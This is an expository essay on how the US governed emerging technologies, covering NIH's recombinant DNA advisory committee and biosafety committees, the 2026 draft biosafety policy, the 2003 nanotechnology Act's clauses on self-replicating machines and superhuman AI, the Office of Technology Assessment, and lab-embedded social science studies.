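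The RAC moved on to trials that put recombinant genes into people, reviewing each one individually and in public. No other branch of medical research faced this kind of review. It addressed a different fear from the one in the charter, since the person at risk was usually the patient. In 1997 NIH stopped requiring the RAC's approval for each trial, so the committee could discuss a worrying proposal but not block it. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. It then emerged that researchers in similar trials had not reported most serious adverse events to NIH promptly, though the rules required it.

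NIH ended the RAC's review of individual trials on 26 April 2019. NIH (2019) argued that the Food and Drug Administration already received the same protocols and safety reports and had begun to approve gene therapies as products, and that there was too little evidence to justify treating this research differently from other trials. Most comments on this point supported ending the duplicate paperwork.

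Losing the public discussion was more controversial. Some of the 43 people and organisations that commented said that local biosafety committees relied on the RAC's discussions because they lacked the expertise to judge clinical trials alone. NIH replied that this claim undermined the committees' authority. That may be right, but it leaves open whether the claim was true. One commenter conceded that the RAC had publicly reviewed few trials since NIH amended the Guidelines in 2016, but suggested that members might have chosen to review more if given the opportunity.

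The RAC continued under a new name, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), and was to advise on emerging biotechnologies generally. NIH removed the RAC's duties from the Guidelines and set out the new committee's duties in a charter, though some commenters had objected that a charter would protect the committee's functions less well. The bigger change was that researchers no longer had to send the committee anything, so it could discuss a field but had no routine way of learning about a particular dangerous experiment before it began.

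### How well the local committees work

Institutional biosafety committees now do most of the reviewing. They know their own laboratories and can visit them. They also work for the institution whose research they review, and most of their members are colleagues of the applicants.

In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of American institutions for their committees' minutes and reported that some committees rarely or never met. The group had an agenda, but it was hard to dismiss after it uncovered a serious case at Texas A&M University. A researcher had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory there in 2006. The university didn't tell the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for more than a year, by which time the group was asking for the university's records. The agency suspended the university's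 work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid $1 million. The agency could act so forcefully because Congress had passed laws on those pathogens that apply to anyone who keeps them.

More recent evidence comes mostly from people inside the system. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed its members in 2025 and 2026 and sent NIH a summary. In one of the most popular comments, a member complained of "wildly" different interpretations of laboratory safety between institutions and asked NIH to consider safety records when awarding grants. Another member noticed that nearly all the biosafety staff who contributed to NIH's consultation were speaking for themselves rather than their employers, and took this as a sign that institutional leaders weren't interested. Several wanted biosafety committees to have the same standing as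 the boards that review research on people and animals. The commenters chose to take part and would benefit from more authority, so their views show what frustrates them but can't be used to estimate how often oversight fails.

NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* explains that institutions must currently report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days, and certain exposures immediately. These reports are hard to interpret because a low number may come from a careful laboratory or from one that doesn't report. One ABSA member asked NIH to find out whether some institutions under-report. Until somebody does, it would be unwise to rank institutions by the number of accidents they report.

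For meetings from 1 June 2025 onwards, committees must also post their minutes on a public website. VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* (2026) record a 24-minute meeting on 11 February 2026, with nine voting members present, including two community representatives. The committee agreed that approvals should last three years, except for studies that need screening for possible misuse, which it would review annually. The minutes show no discussion of any particular experiment. They list nine votes in favour, none against and ten abstentions, although only nine voting members were present. An outsider can now check that a committee meets and has enough members, which the Sunshine Project had struggled to do, but would need much more information to judge whether those members understand the risks.

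A contributor to *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls biosafety an "unfunded mandate" and says a limited amount of research gets substantial oversight while much of the rest gets little. The contributor supports a proposal for a single national agency for biosafety and biosecurity. This would make review more independent, since the agency's inspectors would not be reviewing their own colleagues.

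### What the absence of a disaster shows

Recombinant DNA has caused no known public health disaster in about fifty years. People cite this as proof both that the committees worked and that they were unnecessary.

After 1981, biologists did a great many experiments with the standard laboratory strain that were exempt from committee approval, and no epidemic followed. Committee review therefore can't have made those experiments safe, and the original fear was probably wrong for most of them. The same argument doesn't work for experiments with dangerous pathogens, because those stayed under review and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

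The record is also weaker evidence against a rare catastrophe than it looks. If *n* similar experiments pass without an accident, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible risk per experiment, at 95% confidence, at about 3/*n*. A million safe experiments would therefore be compatible with a risk of up to three in a million. That is very reassuring if an accident would harm one technician, but if it would start an epidemic that killed a million people, the same risk means an average of up to three deaths per experiment. The true risk may be far lower, but only knowledge of the biology can show that. The rule also applies only to similar experiments, so a million safe experiments with harmless bacteria are almost no evidence that one with influenza is safe.

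The word "known" also matters, because an epidemic would be hard to miss, but a laboratory worker's ordinary-looking fever would be easy to overlook, especially if the institution preferred not to report it.

### Rewriting the rules in 2025 and 2026

The fear of 1974 was about joining DNA, and whether the Guidelines apply still depends on the use of that technique. A scientist who adds a gene to a fairly harmless microbe may need committee approval, while one who grows a natural pathogen may not. Many committees review all work with pathogens anyway, though the Guidelines don't require it. Unmodified organisms can also escape from laboratories. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, died of smallpox, almost certainly from virus kept in a laboratory there.

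On 9 September 2025, NIH director Bhattacharya announced a plan to extend biosafety oversight to risks beyond recombinant DNA and to reduce "red tape" for research that no longer needed it (*NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*, 2025). He also invited institutions to consider whether their biosafety committees had the same support as their other review boards.

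NIH then spent months collecting opinions, some of which conflicted. In NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter control of pathogen research asks for a policy that applies to everybody and for Congress to make it law. Some of the microbiologists in NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) wanted local biosafety officers to decide more without asking NIH. The microbiologists disagreed about whether biosafety committees should review plant research.

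NIH published a draft policy on 19 August 2026. It would replace the Guidelines entirely. NIH (2026) also issued a comparison of the two, from which these are some of the main changes:

| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Biohazards that may harm human health, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions |
| Genetically modified plants | Some experiments need approval | Not covered |
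| Low-risk work | No delegated review | One member or a small group may approve it |
| Lowering containment | Always needs NIH approval | NIH decides first requests for the more dangerous agents; committees decide many others |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom of information requests | Posted on the institution's website |

Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), committees would still need at least five members, two of them unaffiliated with the institution. Members could not vote on projects in which they were involved or had a financial interest, though they would count towards the quorum. Researchers would need approval from both NIH and their committee for new or newly discovered agents without a recommended containment level. The draft's definition of new agents includes organisms designed with the help of AI. A separate federal policy from July 2026 covers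 dangerous gain-of-function research.

The draft is stricter about accidents. Institutions would have to tell NIH about serious incidents immediately and send a full report within 30 days. They would also have to publish reports of the less serious incidents that only their own committee reviews. Publicity could make people more reluctant to report, so institutions could send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre. NIH would not use these reports to punish anyone unless the incident had led to an infection or a release into the environment. That seems sensible, because near misses are much more common than disasters and can teach people a lot about preventing them.

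NIH would still enforce the policy through its funding. It could add conditions to a grant or end it, and a violation could affect an institution's future funding. The policy would apply to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, even if somebody else paid for the project. It would not cover a company or private institute with no NIH funding, as would have been the case in 1976. In the draft, NIH encourages such laboratories to follow the policy voluntarily, and it has asked for suggestions on how to persuade them.

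NIH is taking comments until 19 October 2026, and as of early October it had not issued a final policy. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final policy, so they could not apply before the second half of April 2027.

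## From grey goo to a federal nanotechnology law

Congress let the recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s lapse, but it passed a law on nanotechnology. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) mentions self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, and artificial intelligence beyond human capacity. These subjects take up only a few clauses because the law's main purpose was to fund research.

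The federal programme began before most of the public alarm. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies, in January 2000, about three months before Bill Joy's essay appeared in *Wired*. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan 2006), an analysis of the Act, puts federal funding at $270 million in 2000 and $770 million in 2003. The Initiative defines nanotechnology broadly, as work on matter at roughly one to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) that uses the unusual properties found at that scale. Drexler's molecular machines were a small and disputed part of this field, whose products already on sale included stain-resistant trousers and some sunscreens.

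The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of basic research, held a workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology in 2000 and published the report in 2001. Participants recommended that NSF's nanotechnology centres also do social and economic research, but little came of this at first. The House Committee on Science's hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), quotes a National Academy of Sciences review that explains why. NSF invited proposals on societal implications for fiscal year 2001, received few and funded none. The subject was one of six extras that applicants could include, and social scientists had to compete with engineers for the same money. No social scientists sat on NSF's review committees. NSF later required applicants for new nanotechnology fabrication centres to address societal implications.

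### *Prey* and the April 2003 hearing

In November 2002 Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of tiny robots that escapes from a company's plant in the Nevada desert. The robots copy themselves, evolve quickly and start to hunt people. Crichton, like Joy before him, combined the fear that machines might multiply out of control with the fear that they might outthink people, and both fears appear in the Act.

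The House Committee on Science held its hearing on 9 April 2003, while considering H.R. 766, a bill to establish the Initiative in law. The hearing charter, a briefing paper for members, cites Joy's essay and Crichton's novel near the start. According to the charter, many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but he had energised the debate and Crichton had brought it to a wider public. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called grey goo the "most extravagant fear" about nanotechnology. He said he did not share it and was more worried that the debate itself would turn into grey goo.

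The four witnesses disagreed about which dangers deserved attention. Ray Kurzweil thought self-replication was the greatest danger, especially if it was deliberately abused, and wanted far more money for defensive technologies. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, pointed out that the Initiative's technical goals did not include self-replicating machines. She wanted research on nanoparticles, which were already in cosmetics and could get into parts of the body that larger particles could not. She guessed that less than 1% of the nearly $1 billion due to be spent on nanotechnology that year would go to studying its effects on society and the environment. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes molecular manufacturing, asked for a panel of unbiased physicists to decide whether the technology was feasible.

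Langdon Winner saw nanotechnology as a case of the "reverse adaptation" he had described in *Autonomous Technology*. He told the committee that researchers had powerful tools and were looking for uses that would attract funding, when they should start from the country's needs. Semiconductor Digest reported that he wondered whether much of the money would be "badly wasted". Winner (2003) wrote on his blog the next day that he had been the only witness to question the basic rationale for supporting the field.

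Winner said he knew too little to judge whether grey goo or any of the other scenarios was likely, and he doubted that anyone else could. When Boehlert asked each witness for the most serious legitimate concern, Winner named irreversible harm. He wanted researchers to test new materials and processes on a limited scale, under controlled conditions, before releasing them. His reasoning resembles that behind the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, and it applies whether or not anyone can build a replicator.

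Winner mainly proposed small panels of ordinary citizens, selected much as courts select juries. They would study documents, question experts, listen to opposing arguments and write advice on policy. Like the Cambridge board of 1976, they would have had no power to give orders. He preferred them to a new profession of nanotechnology ethicists because he thought academics who study the ethics of a technology tend to become too close to its developers. He remarked that bioethicists "rarely say 'no'". He suggested that the panels first consider whether military nanotechnology would make people safer and whether industrial uses would create or eliminate jobs.

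Representative Dana Rohrabacher objected that such panels would give a forum to "the very nuts" whom scientists were trying to overcome. Kurzweil replied that public discussion was better than the complete breakdown that had occurred in Europe over genetically modified food.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was more interested in machine intelligence than in grey goo. He called intelligence the most explosive thing in the universe and asked the witnesses how long it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin 45, and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner said he hoped it would never happen and questioned why public money should pay for it.

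### How the clauses got into the Act

According to the charter's summary, the bill before the committee in April already provided for research on societal and ethical concerns and for an outside review every three years, but the summary mentions no study of replicators. By 6 May, when the House Committee on Science published its report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the amended bill ordered two special studies. One would determine whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, much as Peterson had asked. The other would consider whether safe nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, including for self-replicating machines. The timing suggests that the hearing, or the lobbying around it, put replicators into the bill.

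The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reports a "spirited debate" about invasions by grey goo at the session where the committee amended the bill. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* reports that Sherman sponsored an amendment on the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence", which became part of the bill. He and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice University, also tried to reserve 5% of the research money for studies of societal and ethical implications. They took the figure from the Human Genome Project, but the committee voted the proposal down.

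The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19. By then it included small panels of citizens, according to Semiconductor Digest's *House hands over $2.36 billion to nanotech; next stop is the Senate* (2003). The panels probably came from an amendment by Eddie Bernice Johnson, the only amendment the House accepted in the floor debate that AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) describes. The Senate passed an amended version on 18 November, the House agreed to it two days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December.

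Several provisions changed between the committee's bill and the final Act:

| | Committee's bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | "nonhuman intelligence" | "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing, with a timescale and research agenda if it proved feasible | Molecular self-assembly |
| Study of safeguards | Within six years | In the first three-yearly review, due by 10 June 2005 |
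| Public involvement | General outreach | Regular public discussions, with citizens' panels as one option |

Section 2(b)(10) of the Act requires the national programme to ensure that "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" are considered while nanotechnology is being developed. The section's two examples are using nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and using it to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. It covers AI only as something that nanotechnology might help to produce, which is how Sherman had put the question to the witnesses.

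Section 5 of the law ordered the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to carry out both special studies. Section 5(c) required the Council to assess the need for "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for responsible development. The list of subjects begins with self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release in natural environments, followed by encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and AI. Encryption was probably included because some people hoped to encrypt a replicator's building instructions so that nobody could copy or alter them.

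The final wording of section 5(b) changed the subject of the feasibility study to molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without anything placing them one by one, as soap molecules do in the film of a bubble. Chemists already knew that this happened, though how much could be manufactured that way was still an open question. The dispute over Drexler's proposal was about whether a machine could put molecules in chosen positions. Peterson had wanted physicists to settle that dispute, but a panel that followed the final wording strictly could leave it out. Congress therefore asked whether self-replicating machines needed safeguards but did not clearly ask whether anyone could build them.

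### What the Act did not create

The Act did not require licences for nanotechnology research, set up a committee to review experiments before they began, or give any official the power to stop them. Even a scientist with a federal grant did not need permission under the Act to build a free-living replicator. NIH's 1976 Guidelines had been much stricter with its grantees.

The Act came closest to imposing a binding rule on researchers through a funding condition, which required interdisciplinary nanotechnology centres set up under the programme to include activities on societal, ethical and environmental concerns. It also provided for a centre to study these concerns. An advisory panel, with members mainly from universities and industry, had to judge whether the programme was addressing them adequately, but it could only advise. The council of officials that ran the programme had to consider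 suggestions from public discussions but could reject them. Congress also required an annual account of spending on societal activities, which would at least show whether agencies were funding any.

Congress can hardly be faulted for not licensing replicators, because nobody was close to building one. The case for regulating nanoparticles was stronger, since people were already using products that contained them, but the Act provided no new powers to regulate those either. It authorised roughly $3.7 billion for fiscal years 2005 to 2008, of which about $25 million, or 0.7%, was for the Environmental Protection Agency.

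### Speed and reflection

Fisher and Mahajan argue that Congress asked for two incompatible things, rapid commercial development and attention to societal concerns. Of the eleven activities the Act lists for the programme, seven deal with research, training and facilities, three with economic competition, including "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology by private companies, and only one, section 2(b)(10), with societal concerns. Considering those concerns properly would mean thinking carefully about whether and how to develop a technology, which takes time, and companies in a hurry to sell products have little reason to wait.

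How serious the commitment to reflection is depends on the methods that section 2(b)(10) prescribes. Agencies have to fund research on societal concerns and publish the results, but engineers are free to ignore them. Centres have to include activities on these concerns, though an ethicist at a centre could still have no effect on the chemists' research. Fisher and Mahajan see more promise in the instruction to integrate societal research with technical research "insofar as possible", because this could change what engineers build. They knew of no earlier federal technology programme that had integrated the two. The Act also calls for public discussions, which could bring in people from outside both kinds of research.

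They leave open whether the law would lead to a new way of doing research or whether its societal studies would turn out to be a smokescreen for rapid development. They see the same ambiguity in the clause on AI, which could be a sensible precaution against an unlikely but very serious outcome or an empty concession to popular worries. The defeat of the 5% amendment suggested to them that critics might have reason to doubt Congress's intentions. But John Marburger, the President's science adviser, called the societal provisions "heavy machinery" on the day the Act became law and thought they showed extraordinary interest on Congress's part.

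The 5% vote is weak evidence of what members intended, since a member could support this research and still dislike fixed budget shares. The vote probably mattered more for its practical effect. NSF had already shown in 2001 that inviting projects without reserving money for them could produce none. Five percent of the sums in the final Act would have been about $184 million over four years.

Fisher and Mahajan are right about the tension in the Act's text, but it need not cause much trouble in practice. An agency can obey both instructions by paying one group to develop a technology quickly and another to study its consequences. The instructions conflict only if the second group finds a reason to slow down. The Act didn't give anyone authority to act on such a finding, so development would normally continue.

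### How much the fear explains

Fear of replicators meets some of the tests for whether a fear shaped an institution. It predated the Act, the hearing charter cites it, and section 5(c) names self-replicating machines and their release. But Congress responded by ordering a study, and most of the Act is unrelated to the fear.

International competition explains the Act as a whole much better. Several members of the House repeated NSF's estimate that the world market for nanotechnology could reach $1 trillion by 2015, and AIP reports that they worried about falling behind Japan, South Korea and Europe. Mike Honda, who had introduced the bill with Boehlert, said the United States "must be first across the finish line". One official counted at least 30 countries with national programmes or activities. Competition explains the funding and the emphasis on rapid deployment, but not why Congress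 added a programme of research on ethical issues.

The reaction against genetically modified crops explains that programme better. European resistance to these crops had hurt American exporters, and members and witnesses repeatedly brought it up at the April hearing. Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, said that researchers could not simply tell the public "Trust us. It is safe." Nick Smith, a Republican from Michigan, hoped that research on societal concerns would weaken groups calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech hearing gets Congress thinking on a grand small scale* reports that at a hearing in March, Phil Gingrey asked whether nanotechnology had any problems as explosive as human cloning. Six days after the signing, Philip Bond, an official at the Department of Commerce, said that the government had to identify and address legitimate ethical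 issues "as a business proposition".

Many legislators, then, seem to have worried less about replicators than about voters and customers who might fear them. They had little evidence that the public was panicking. Fisher and Mahajan mention a survey from a few months after the Act passed, which found that Americans generally viewed nanotechnology favourably, though most had little trust in the industry's leaders to protect them from the risks.

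Without Joy and Crichton, Congress would probably still have passed a nanotechnology law with some provision for societal research. NSF's workshop and the National Academy of Sciences had both recommended such research for broader reasons, and the bill already included it before the hearing. The clauses on self-replicating machines are much harder to explain without the fear of such machines. Sherman, who was thinking about what might replace human beings as the dominant species, had the most influence on the AI clause.

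In her testimony, Peterson used the dangers of molecular manufacturing to argue for staying ahead in it, whereas Joy had used similar dangers to argue for giving up the research. She agreed that the technology could cause accidents and, more seriously, that people could use it to make weapons. She concluded that the United States and other democracies should build it quickly, because giving up the lead would amount to "unilateral disarmament". She also argued that a project started soon would have to be large and therefore easy to watch, while a small group might later manage it in secret. She cited estimates that a focused project could succeed in 10 to 15 years.

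### The Foresight guidelines

Peterson also told the committee that safety rules already existed in draft. The Foresight Institute, which she had co-founded in 1986, started drafting its guidelines on molecular nanotechnology in 1999 and put them on the web for criticism. Lewis (2009) compares them with the outcome of Asilomar and quotes the main rule from the June 2000 draft: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The April 2006 version went further and called for manufacturing systems that needed no autonomous replication. By then Drexler and Phoenix had published their case for fixed factories.

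The guidelines drew on the history of recombinant DNA. Lewis notes that the 2000 draft cited Asilomar as a precedent for self-regulation by a field. The rule about natural environments also resembles NIH's biological containment, but NIH had specified a limit and tests. The 2000 rule did not specify how a developer would prove that a replicator complied, and no replicator existed to test.

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, criticised the guidelines in 2006 for giving replication too much attention. She wrote that nearly half of them dealt with it, even though they seemed to treat it as unnecessary and unlikely. She proposed a treaty that would give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators. Kurzweil responded that a defence against hostile replicators would itself have to replicate, so a complete ban might leave people without protection. Lewis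 thought the focus on replication distracted people from more important problems.

The guidelines were not legally binding, and Peterson told Congress that implementing them would depend on the cooperation of private companies. The biologists at Asilomar had a reason to accept rules because they wanted to resume their experiments. As Lewis points out, nobody in nanotechnology was waiting for guidelines to start work, because self-replicating systems were still decades away. It therefore means very little that no one is known to have broken the rule on replicators.

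Unlike NIH, the Foresight Institute could not withhold grants, but the federal agencies in the nanotechnology programme could. They could have made the rule on replicators a condition of their grants, which would have disrupted almost no research, since hardly anyone was trying to build a replicator. Congress did not require this, and instead asked the National Research Council whether such guidelines were needed.

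## Assessment programmes: studying consequences without the power to stop research

An assessment programme pays people to study what a technology may do to society, but it cannot stop any research. It studies a whole field and publishes its findings, which scientists in that field are free to ignore. A review committee can refuse a proposal, but it reads only one at a time, and the Common Rule forbids review boards to weigh the long-range effects of new knowledge, which assessment programmes exist to consider.

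The 2003 nanotechnology Act relied almost entirely on assessment programmes, which could study the consequences of research but not stop it. The United States had already tried two, one attached to Congress and one to the Human Genome Project.

### An early warning office for Congress

In 1963 Emilio Daddario, a Democrat from Connecticut, took charge of a new House subcommittee on science. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) reports that his first statement of its purpose mentioned a fear that the "galloping technical revolution" was leaving people too little time to direct it wisely. Winner later examined a similar complaint in *Autonomous Technology*. The fear then came to focus on pollution, and in 1966 Daddario proposed that Congress have a way to assess new technologies before their side effects appeared.

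Congress also wanted its own experts because the president had plenty of scientific advisers and it had hardly any. Members often had to judge a programme on the word of the people who would spend the money. George Miller, who chaired the full committee, protested that members were not "rubber stamps" for the executive branch. Kunkle thinks this rivalry between the branches did more to create the office than worry about technology did.

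The bill's history supports him. Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that human societies were too complex for any committee to trace the effects of a technology, and that charging polluters a fee would be better. Opponents called the idea "technology arrestment". Daddario answered that he did not intend to regulate every gadget, and he and his allies began to talk less about controlling technology and more about keeping Congress informed. When the House debated the bill in February 1972, Jack Brooks of Texas complained that the president would in effect control seven of the eleven seats on the office's board. The House gave all the seats to members of Congress and passed the bill by 256 to 118.

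The *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* created the Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications" of the likely benefits and harms of technology. Committee chairmen and the office's board could request a study, and its director could start one after consulting the board, but outside scientists and members of the public could do neither. The office reported its findings to Congress and had no authority over research.

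The Office of Technology Assessment gave few early warnings. Its board chose the first study, on generic drugs, without waiting for the office's advisory council of outside experts to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 after the board had sidelined the council. The office's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects to investigate and stayed barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests and stayed for 14 years. In 1984 the office opposed the Reagan administration's missile defence plan, and the administration accused it of exposing defence secrets. The charge did not hold up, but the office mostly avoided contentious subjects afterwards.

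The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 publications by the office in just over two decades, including background papers and workshop proceedings. Many readers found them balanced and authoritative, but critics said they took too long to be useful in legislating and duplicated other agencies' work. Congress ended the office's funding in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government, and it closed on 29 September. Houghton (1995), in *In Memoriam*, thanked its staff of more than 200 on behalf of the House. Kunkle, writing that year, pointed out that the office's caution had made it easier to attack. It had survived by answering committees' questions, but doing only that made it look replaceable.

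The office's stated purpose came from the fear that technology was advancing too fast for political control, but rivalry with the White House better explains who ran the office and what it worked on.

### A share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole of human DNA, began in 1990 with money reserved for studying its ethical and social consequences. James Watson, the first head of NIH's genome office, who had been so impatient with the pause at Asilomar, had promised in 1988 to spend part of the office's budget this way. NIH set aside 3% at first and later 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. People feared that insurers and employers would use genetic information against them, and they remembered what governments had done in the name of eugenics.

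The fixed share avoided the problem NSF had with nanotechnology in 2001, when it reserved no money for social research, but it gave the ethicists little influence on the science. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) complained that such work was poorly integrated into both science policy and research itself. Scholars with these grants usually studied the project from outside and could only point out problems.

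The lack of power to stop research probably mattered less for the genome project than it might seem. The feared harms would come from how insurers and employers used the results, so laboratories could not have prevented them by sequencing DNA differently. Legislation could, and in 2008 Congress banned genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment. That was 18 years after the assessment programme began, and it is hard to say how much the programme's research contributed to the law.

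### Real-time technology assessment

David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, using nanotechnology as their example, wanted social scientists to be present while researchers were still deciding what to do. They found Joy's forecast of disaster and the government's promises equally extreme, and argued that society did not have to determine which was right. Building codes limit hurricane damage even though nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance. Guston and Sarewitz recommended a similar approach to technology: taking small steps, watching closely and correcting mistakes.

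Their method has four parts, which run at the same time. Some researchers study how society responded to comparable technologies in the past. Others map which laboratories are doing what, or track public attitudes through surveys and media coverage. The fourth part brings scientists and the public together, roughly as follows:

1. The assessors choose a laboratory from the map and write a scenario, S, of what its research might lead to.
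2. Scientists from the laboratory meet members of the public, and together they work out alternative scenarios, S′ and S″.
3. The scientists discuss these with colleagues and may change their research questions or the applications they pursue.
4. The public participants learn about the research and its possible uses.
5. Both groups record what they did and thought, in interviews, surveys or diaries.
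6. The assessors check whether the research has moved towards S′ or S″ and away from S.

One example is artificial zeolites, crystals with tiny pores that could float in dirty air and trap pollutants. People would presumably breathe the crystals in. If the idea were discussed early, someone might raise that objection while chemists could still choose another design, before a company had built a factory.

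If a laboratory ends up closer to S′, the last step can't show that the meetings caused the change, because scientists often change their plans for other reasons. The assessors would need to compare it with similar laboratories that had held no meetings.

The advice to take small steps also works only if mistakes can be corrected, a condition that the hurricane comparison obscures and that would not hold in the runaway scenario. Guston and Sarewitz may be right that society can manage zeolites without settling Joy's forecast. But if one release of a replicator could consume the biosphere, people would need some idea of how likely that was before they took the step that might cause it.

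### The nanotechnology centres and anticipatory governance

After the 2003 Act, the federal government established two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, which opened in 2005 at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Guston directed the Arizona centre, where real-time technology assessment became part of a broader programme called anticipatory governance. Anticipatory governance aims to build a society's ability to manage technologies while they are still easy to change.

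The worry behind anticipatory governance draws on history and is about the size and speed of change in general, rather than replicators in particular. In *Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Sarewitz observes that two centuries of innovation have repeatedly transformed society and played a part in "a few cataclysms", and that new waves of change may be approaching.

Anticipatory governance begins with foresight, in which researchers describe several plausible futures for a technology without claiming that any of them will happen. They then present these futures to members of the public, who say which they would welcome and what bothers them. Finally, social scientists go into laboratories and raise these questions with the people doing the experiments. The centre called this last activity integration, and its effects are the best documented of the three.

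### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, who had written with the engineer Roop Mahajan about the Act's conflicting aims, spent 33 months as an observer in an engineering laboratory. He wanted to know whether regular conversation could make researchers more aware of the social side of their decisions. According to a summary on the web page *nanotechnology and society*, he did not try to change those decisions, but one researcher changed several anyway.

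That study covered a single laboratory, so Fisher set out to repeat it elsewhere. CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)* reports that NSF granted $540,000 in April 2009 for 20 studies. The project eventually coordinated 30, in 13 countries. Each placed a social scientist, often a doctoral student, in a laboratory for a planned 12 weeks. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and similar fields. The visitor was supposed to discuss current decisions with the researchers using a set list of questions, such as what they were trying to achieve, what else they could do and whom the work might affect. The researchers decided whether to act on anything that came up.

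Many researchers at first denied having any choices to make. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) quotes a laboratory director who said, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, after finishing one of the study's exercises, a researcher exclaimed that he had just made a decision.

Some laboratories also changed their practices. In one, several people started wearing lab coats again after the visitor asked about safety during a presentation. In another, a researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stuck to plates had found nothing in the wet part of the cycle. He switched to the dry part, an option that had come up in an earlier discussion, and got much more revealing results. A third researcher called a conversation about the disposal of nanomaterials "a waste of time", but soon afterwards he stopped throwing them out with the municipal rubbish. He then called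 a meeting to decide whether they counted as hazardous waste, but the group could not decide.

Fisher's final report, copied on Grantome, says that researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies. In 83% they deliberated more about values, and in 66% they made practical adjustments to procedures or the direction of research. The visitors did not all use the list of questions, which allows a comparison. These counts follow from the percentages in the report:

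| Use of the set questions | Studies | Studies with changes in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| Not used to structure discussions | 8 | 0 |

The questions may not have caused this pattern. The visitors chose whether to use them, which was probably easier in a friendly laboratory, and such a laboratory might also have been readier to change. The people who recorded the changes were the ones who had tried to encourage reflection. There were no laboratories without a visitor for comparison, and most laboratories adjust something over 12 weeks.

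The changes were also mostly modest. Several improved the research itself, such as one that shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. In none of the examples did a scientist give up a project because of its possible effects on society. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted, and suggested that these were the ones that served a student's own research. These examples are reasonable evidence that conversation can improve habits in a willing laboratory, but they give little reason to expect that it would restrain a laboratory if its most exciting experiment were also its most dangerous.

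The argument over the rubbish shows another limit of such discussions. They can reveal gaps in policy, but someone with authority still has to fill them. The researcher stopped a doubtful practice, but nobody in the room could say what the rule was or should be. He and his visitor concluded that finding such gaps makes the discussions useful.

### Do the programmes only absorb worry?

Critics suspect, with some grounds, that governments fund studies of a technology's consequences so that they can develop it undisturbed. At least one supporter of the 2003 Act, Nick Smith, hoped that such studies would weaken calls for a moratorium. Bosso's *Settling into the midstream?* (2016) reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on the governance of nanotechnology and found that those from 2003 to 2005 repeatedly warned of a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. The remedy they usually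 proposed was to educate the public.

Guston and Sarewitz's proposal is ambiguous about whether assessment should change research or win public acceptance for it. They wanted to identify potential "showstoppers" early. An assessor who finds such an objection can help scientists remove its cause or persuade people that it doesn't matter. The procedure is the same in both cases until someone decides how to use the findings.

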